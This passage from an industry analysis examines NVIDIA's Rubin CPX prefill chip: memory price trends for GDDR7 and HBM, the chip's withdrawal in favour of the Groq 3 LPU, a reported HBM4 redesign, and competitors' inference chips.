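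In 2025, Samsung had the most GDDR7 to offer because SK hynix and Micron had committed their wafers to HBM and other products. Samsung therefore got most of the large, urgent memory orders that NVIDIA placed for RTX PRO cards. NVIDIA planned to sell these cards in China in place of the H20, a data-center chip that needed a US export license, but the US government then resumed issuing H20 licenses. Patel and colleagues thought Rubin CPX could also bring Samsung GDDR7 orders. However, they expected Rubin CPX to need memory that runs at 32 gigabits per second per line, and the RTX PRO 6000's runs at 28, so chips left over from the earlier orders might not have been fast enough.

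TrendForce had expected the RTX PRO 6000 to remain the main use for NVIDIA's GDDR7 in 2026, with production of CPX systems increasing only at the end of the year or in 2027. By July the card had created less demand for GDDR7 than expected, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). GDDR7 still remained scarce and its price rose, because manufacturers moved production to other kinds of memory.

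Rubin CPX might also have needed GDDR7 chips that were especially hard to get. Patel and colleagues describe memory chips on both sides of the board, which normally means 32 chips for 512 data lines. Each chip would have had to hold 4 GB to reach 128 GB in total. Most graphics cards use 2 GB chips, and even 3 GB chips were very expensive by the summer of 2026.

### How the price gap changed

The following table converts reported prices to dollars per gigabyte. The late-2025 GDDR7 figure is TechSpot's estimate, and the July 2026 figures come from a later TechSpot article, which prices a 2 GB chip at $20 and a 3 GB chip at $60 to $70. The figure for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, comes from *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The article also reports that Samsung was asking about $32 per gigabyte for HBM4 in 2027, the same price that Cantor heard SK hynix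 had agreed with NVIDIA. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that the price of a 36 GB HBM4 stack could rise from $600 to $1,300.

| Memory | Period | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 | late 2025 | about $3 |
| GDDR7, 2 GB chips | July 2026 | about $10 |
| GDDR7, 3 GB chips | July 2026 | $20–23 |
| HBM3E | October 2026 | about $12 |
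| HBM4 | 2026 | about $17 |
| HBM4 | 2027 | $32–36 |

These numbers are rough. HBM makers sell under confidential contracts, as Stanford's *Memory Prices* points out, so the published HBM prices are analysts' estimates. The GDDR7 prices are for graphics-card memory, and NVIDIA may pay less. Graphics memory prices are clearly rising, however. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's DLSS 5 Could Boost Graphics DRAM Demand* (2026) reports that the older GDDR6 tripled in price, from $2.80 to $8.40 per gigabyte, between late October 2025 and September 2026.

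The research firm Counterpoint, cited by GamesBeat, reported that HBM3E prices fell in the year to mid-2026. HBM3E therefore probably cost at least four times as much as GDDR7 in 2025. Patel and colleagues assumed a smaller gap, perhaps because they allowed for the faster and larger chips that Rubin CPX needed. By July 2026, HBM4 cost only about 1.7 times as much as GDDR7 in 2 GB chips, and less than GDDR7 in 3 GB chips.

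The price gap between HBM and other DRAM narrowed because HBM makers set their prices once a year. NVIDIA began negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power than sellers, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Then demand from AI servers caused a general shortage of DRAM. HBM3E had sold for four to five times the price of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, but in December 2025 TrendForce expected the ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. The ratio fell quickly, and TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found HBM selling at nearly the same price as other DRAM, although it costs about three times as much to make.

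Chu and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that this had removed much of GDDR7's cost advantage for prefill. NVIDIA was already considering HBM for prefill, including the older HBM3E. Half the memory of a GB300 would give a chip 144 GB and 4 TB/s, twice the bandwidth planned for Rubin CPX. At $12 per gigabyte, it would cost about $1,700. Rubin CPX's 128 GB of GDDR7 would cost about $1,300 at the price of 2 GB chips and $2,600 to $3,000 at the price of 3 GB chips. HBM would still need more expensive packaging, but the memory itself no longer clearly cost more.

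The gap is likely to widen again in 2027. Since early 2026, makers have earned more from a wafer of DDR5 than from a wafer of HBM. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) describes Korean reports that SK hynix was converting fewer production lines to HBM4 and making more ordinary DRAM. Customers who want more HBM have to pay enough to reverse that choice. *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (TrendForce, 2026) cites forecasts that average HBM prices will rise by more than 50%, including a forecast of 79% from the bank UBS. TrendForce itself expects a 121% rise, partly because the more expensive HBM4 will make up a larger share of sales. At the reported 2027 prices, HBM4 would cost more than three times as much as 2 GB GDDR7 chips did in July 2026, though the gap in 2027 would be smaller if GDDR7 prices keep rising too.

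### Too expensive, too slow to improve or too scarce

A limit to HBM can mean that it is too expensive for a task, improves too slowly, or is in short supply.

The evidence that HBM is too expensive for prefill was good in 2025 but much weaker in 2026, when GDDR7's price caught up with HBM's. HBM's higher prices for 2027 may strengthen that evidence again, but they have not made HBM unaffordable for NVIDIA. The R200's eight stacks cost $4,800 at $600 each and would cost $10,400 at $1,300 each, while Patel and colleagues' NVLink estimate implies a full cluster cost of nearly $80,000 per GPU. Fubon Research estimates that NVIDIA could raise its prices and keep a gross margin of 75% to 80%, even if HBM4 in Rubin systems costs nearly twice as much as HBM3E. Cheaper memory would still save money, but most of NVIDIA's customers appear willing to pay for HBM.

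There is little evidence that HBM improves too slowly. Bandwidth per GPU rose from 3.4 TB/s in the H100 to 8 TB/s in the GB300, and NVIDIA's target for the R200 is 22 TB/s. Arithmetic speed has grown somewhat faster than bandwidth. Compared with the GB200, the first version of the previous generation, the R200 has about 3.5 times the dense 4-bit speed and 2.8 times the bandwidth. Capacity has stopped growing for now, at 288 GB in both the GB300 and the R200. For Rubin Ultra, TrendForce expects 14 to 16 gigabits per second per pin if the next version of HBM, HBM4E, is ready in time, and 11 to 12 if it is not.

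The best-supported reason to use GDDR7 is that HBM is scarce. Memory makers have sold out their HBM, analysts have cut their forecasts for Rubin production, and NVIDIA is considering smaller stacks to ship more GPUs. GDDR7 would ease the shortage even when it costs as much as HBM, because it uses less wafer area. If GDDR7 yields as many bits per wafer as other DRAM does on average, Rubin CPX would have needed about a quarter as much DRAM wafer area as the R200 for the same arithmetic speed. The real saving would probably have been smaller, since fast graphics memory is less dense than ordinary DRAM. NVIDIA would also still have had to persuade memory makers to set aside wafers for GDDR7.

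## Why the chip left the roadmap and what followed

### The withdrawal in March 2026

NVIDIA presented the Rubin generation in detail at the CES trade show in January 2026. Chu and colleagues list the six products in the presentation: the Rubin GPU, the Vera CPU and four networking chips. Rubin CPX was not among them. Its absence meant little at the time, because NVIDIA did not plan to release the chip until the end of the year.

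In March, NVIDIA's CEO Jensen Huang did not mention Rubin CPX in his GTC keynote, and it was missing from his slides. The slides included a new product, the Groq 3 LPU, and Tom's Hardware inferred that it was replacing CPX. Groq was a startup that designed inference chips, and NVIDIA had recently paid $20 billion to license its technology and hire its staff.

Tom's Hardware thought some customers might still get the chip, since they had already adapted their software to it and chipmakers often sell parts not on their roadmaps. NVIDIA had named several early users, including Cursor and Magic, which make AI coding tools, and the video company Runway. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* lists these companies in a short history of the chip and says flatly that NVIDIA had cancelled the chip by GTC.

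NVIDIA's own explanation was less final. "We've pulled CPX," Ian Buck, the vice president who had presented the chip in 2025, told reporters at the conference, according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026). He added that it was "still a good idea" and that NVIDIA would think about it more in the next generation. When a reporter asked whether it was safe to say that the chip would not come out in 2026, Buck avoided a direct answer. Another reporter assumed a 2027 release when asking a question, but Buck gave no date.

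Buck had two main reasons. The first was that NVIDIA could bring out only so many chips in a year, and it wanted the LPU on the market in 2026. The LPU speeds up decode, which he expected to matter most for AI agents that exchange messages with each other at machine speed. Such agents might need a model with one or two trillion parameters to produce about 1,000 tokens per second from a context of 400,000 to 500,000 tokens.

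The second reason was that existing GPUs handle prefill well enough. Buck argued that prefill only determines the wait for the first token, and that an operator can shorten that wait by adding GPUs because the work is easy to divide among them.

Adding R200s for prefill addresses speed better than cost, because the operator still pays for memory bandwidth that prefill leaves idle. Buck conceded that Rubin CPX would have lowered the cost of prefill, and said that the LPU would add nothing for much of the AI market, such as ordinary chatbots and recommendation systems, which standard Vera Rubin racks can serve. NVIDIA thus put the LPU, a premium product for the most demanding customers, ahead of Rubin CPX, which would have made long prompts cheaper for many.

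Buck did not mention memory prices in the session. A month before GTC, Chu and colleagues, who are outside NVIDIA, had argued that the DRAM shortage had removed much of GDDR7's cost advantage. The timing makes it plausible that prices contributed to the decision, but nothing Buck said confirms it.

### What the Groq 3 LPX does

The LPU keeps its data in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor die. Each LPU has 512 MB of it, less than a five-hundredth of the R200's memory capacity, and can read it at 150 TB/s, about seven times the R200's memory bandwidth. An LPU can read everything it holds in 3.4 microseconds, while an R200 needs about 13 milliseconds to read all its HBM.

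NVIDIA sells the LPU in a rack of 256, called the Groq 3 LPX, with a total of 131 GB of SRAM and 315 petaflops at 8-bit precision. Groq's chips can run a model without GPUs, but the weights and the KV cache must then both fit in SRAM, which makes long contexts very expensive. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model needs about 25 GB of cache per 100,000 tokens, so the cache for a single user with a 400,000-token context would fill about three quarters of the rack's memory.

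NVIDIA therefore splits decode itself between the two kinds of chip. For every new token, the data passes back and forth between them as it moves through the model's layers:

1. The Rubin GPUs compute attention, using the KV cache in their HBM, and decide which experts the token needs.
2. They send the intermediate results to the LPUs.
3. The LPUs, which hold the experts' weights, do that part of the calculation and return the result for the next layer.

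The LPUs handle the work that is mostly rereading the same weights, while the GPUs handle everything that grows with the number of users and the length of their contexts. NVIDIA's Dynamo software coordinates the exchange between them.

According to Buck, two LPX racks and one Vera Rubin rack can reach a speed that would otherwise take dozens of LPX racks. He did not say exactly which model this applies to. Two LPX racks hold 262 GB of SRAM, but a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 500 GB at 4 bits. So either the estimate is for a smaller model, or much of the weight data must be stored outside the SRAM.

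The LPU replaced Rubin CPX on the roadmap, but it cannot do the same job. It can perform only about 8 operations for each byte it reads from memory (1.23 petaflops ÷ 150 TB/s), compared with 10,000 for Rubin CPX. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte and requires two operations per token, so an LPU becomes compute-bound with a batch of about four tokens. That suits decode, but a prompt of 100,000 tokens would keep the arithmetic units busy for a long time and leave the fast memory largely unused. The 144 CPX chips in NVIDIA's combined rack would have had about nine times the arithmetic speed of an LPX rack, although in 4-bit rather than 8-bit numbers. With CPX gone, prefill stayed on GPUs with HBM.

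NVIDIA plans further versions of the LPU. Buck said one called LP40 would add NVLink and 4-bit arithmetic. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA藍圖曝AI轉向整機櫃 Rubin Ultra、Groq 3 LPX-Next 2H27接棒* (2026), which draws on information from suppliers, forecasts a rack called Groq 3 LPX-Next for the second half of 2027, alongside Rubin Ultra.

### The reported redesign with HBM4

Rubin CPX showed no sign of progress in the months after GTC. In late May, DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA遭疑棄守Rubin CPX GDDR7與PCB訂單無下文* (2026) reported that orders for the chip's memory and circuit boards had still not appeared and that development had not progressed. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it fits what Buck had said. Without those orders, NVIDIA could hardly have shipped the chip that year.

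Around the end of August, Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst known for his surveys of electronics suppliers, reported that NVIDIA had restarted the project. The fullest account of his findings is 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, on a Chinese financial news site. According to Kuo, NVIDIA had heavily changed the design and planned to start production in the first quarter of 2027.

| | Original plan | Redesign, according to Kuo | Standard Rubin GPU |
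|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB GDDR7 | 168 GB HBM4 | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Arithmetic speed | 60% of the standard GPU | close to the standard GPU | – |
| Maximum power | about 800 W | 2,300 W | 2,300 W |
| Link to nearby chips | PCIe Gen 6 | NVLink, 1–1.5 TB/s | NVLink, 3.6 TB/s |
| Chips per standard GPU | 2 in the combined rack | 1 recommended | – |

The chips would no longer share a rack with the standard GPUs. Eight of them would form a tray, and eight trays with a network switch would form a 64-chip module. Customers could buy one to four modules. NVLink would connect the chips within a tray, and Ethernet would connect the trays to each other and carry the KV cache to the Rubin GPUs for decode. Kuo identifies the rack as the MGX ETL. NVIDIA does offer this type of rack, with either Ethernet or direct links between Groq LPUs running down its spine.

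李 reports that the argument for the new memory is its capacity. A tray would hold about 1.34 TB, which Kuo considers enough for most long prompts and their KV caches. But eight of the original chips would have held 1.02 TB, so the redesign adds less than a third. NVIDIA could probably have added that much capacity more cheaply without switching to HBM.

Bandwidth may have mattered more. Kuo's reported figures do not include it, but the 168 GB capacity suggests seven stacks of 24 GB, since it is not a multiple of the R200's 36 GB stacks. A 24 GB stack would have eight layers of the same dies. Seven stacks running at the R200's speed would provide about 18 to 19 TB/s, roughly nine times the bandwidth of the original design. With a dense model, the chip would then become compute-bound at about 450 tokens, almost the same as a standard R200, instead of 2,500. That would help with short prompts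 and with agents that add only a few hundred tokens per round. This is a guess from one number, and NVIDIA could reach 168 GB in other ways.

The return of NVLink would also remove a weakness of the original. A tray could hold several copies of DeepSeek V3, and its chips could split each layer between them instead of passing every prompt through a pipeline. If Kuo's figure includes both directions, as the usual 3.6 TB/s for the standard GPU does, the link would be about four to six times as fast as the planned PCIe connection. With experts spread over the chips, the link could carry roughly 150,000 to 225,000 tokens per second for each chip, which is still only a third to a half of the peak rate of a chip with the R200's arithmetic speed.

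The redesign therefore looks much like a standard Rubin GPU with less memory and a slower link. Kuo calls it the best-value option for long-context prefill. It needs 120 GB less HBM4 than an R200, which would save about $4,000 at the prices reported for 2027. Pairing one with each decode GPU would take 21% less HBM than using two R200s. The original chip would have needed no HBM. On paper, it would also have done more arithmetic per watt, with about 23 dense petaflops per kilowatt including its memory, compared with 14 or 15 for the redesign if the redesign matches the R200's speed.

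Kuo's account also weakens Buck's argument that prefill can wait. Kuo estimates that processing prompts and building KV caches now make up more than half of all inference work. If that is right, prefill accounts for a large part of an operator's bill as well as the wait for the first word.

Only one analyst's survey of suppliers supports the revival, and plans at that stage often change. But the revival is more credible because Buck had earlier said that NVIDIA was keeping the idea for later, and Chu and colleagues had reported in February that the company was considering HBM for a prefill chip.

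### The conflicting report of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific simulation rather than language models, at the SC26 supercomputing conference. NVIDIA expects it in 2028. The next day, HardverFokusz.hu wrote that NVIDIA had also confirmed that it had cancelled development of Rubin CPX. The article doesn't quote anyone, name a speaker or link to a document.

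Other reports on the announcement offer no visible support for the claim that NVIDIA officially ended Rubin CPX. *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) presents the new chip as an addition for climate, engineering, genomics and finance work, and notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed its memory, power or price. The headlines and summaries of *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026) and *NVIDIA анонсировала ускоритель Rubin HPC для моделирования и обработки данных* (ServerNews, 2026) also cover only the new chip. Reports would normally mention the official end of a product that NVIDIA had promoted so heavily.

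The Hungarian report has several possible explanations. NVIDIA may have dropped the redesign between August and November. Someone at the conference may have been referring to the original GDDR7 chip, which NVIDIA had already withdrawn in March. Or the site may have presented that old withdrawal as new. The report includes no quotation that would show which explanation is correct, so it does not establish that NVIDIA has given up on a prefill chip.

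No source from after March describes NVIDIA as still preparing the GDDR7 version it announced in September 2025. The HBM4 version remains unconfirmed, and the first real test of Kuo's report will be whether production starts in early 2027.

### Did rivals build prefill chips?

When NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, Patel and colleagues predicted that its competitors would have to develop prefill chips, but the largest of them seem to have focused on other things. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described the competition as a race to build racks that work as one machine, and named Amazon's Trainium 3, AMD's MI450X and Google's TPU. All three are general AI processors with HBM that can run both prefill and decode. When Amazon did add a specialized chip that year, it chose one from Cerebras for decode and used Trainium for prefill, much as NVIDIA used Rubin.

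Some cloud companies were considering using less HBM in the next generation of their own chips, according to a TrendForce report carried in 华尔街见闻's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*. This would save scarce memory and be simpler than designing a second chip and its software.

Intel and Qualcomm announced inference chips without HBM in October 2025. Intel's Crescent Island was to have 160 GB of LPDDR5X, originally developed for phones and laptops, and Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026. Qualcomm promised 768 GB of LPDDR per AI200 card, also for 2026. Both companies wanted cheaper memory for the same reasons as NVIDIA, but they presented their chips as processors for inference in general rather than for prompt processing alone. Qualcomm in particular stressed capacity, which helps an operator fit a large model onto few cards.

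The closest match to Rubin CPX was the Ascend 950PR, a chip for prefill and recommendation systems that the Chinese company Huawei announced on 18 September 2025. Huawei planned to give it 128 GB of its own low-cost HBM, with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. A sister chip for decode and training, the 950DT, was to use the same processor die with faster memory at 4 TB/s. Huawei divided inference the same way NVIDIA did, and planned nearly the same memory capacity and bandwidth for its prefill chip.

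None of these three chips is good evidence for the forecast, since all of them appeared within seven weeks of NVIDIA's announcement and chips take years to design. Huawei, which announced its chip nine days after NVIDIA, also had a motive that American companies lack, because US export controls restrict the sale of advanced HBM to China.
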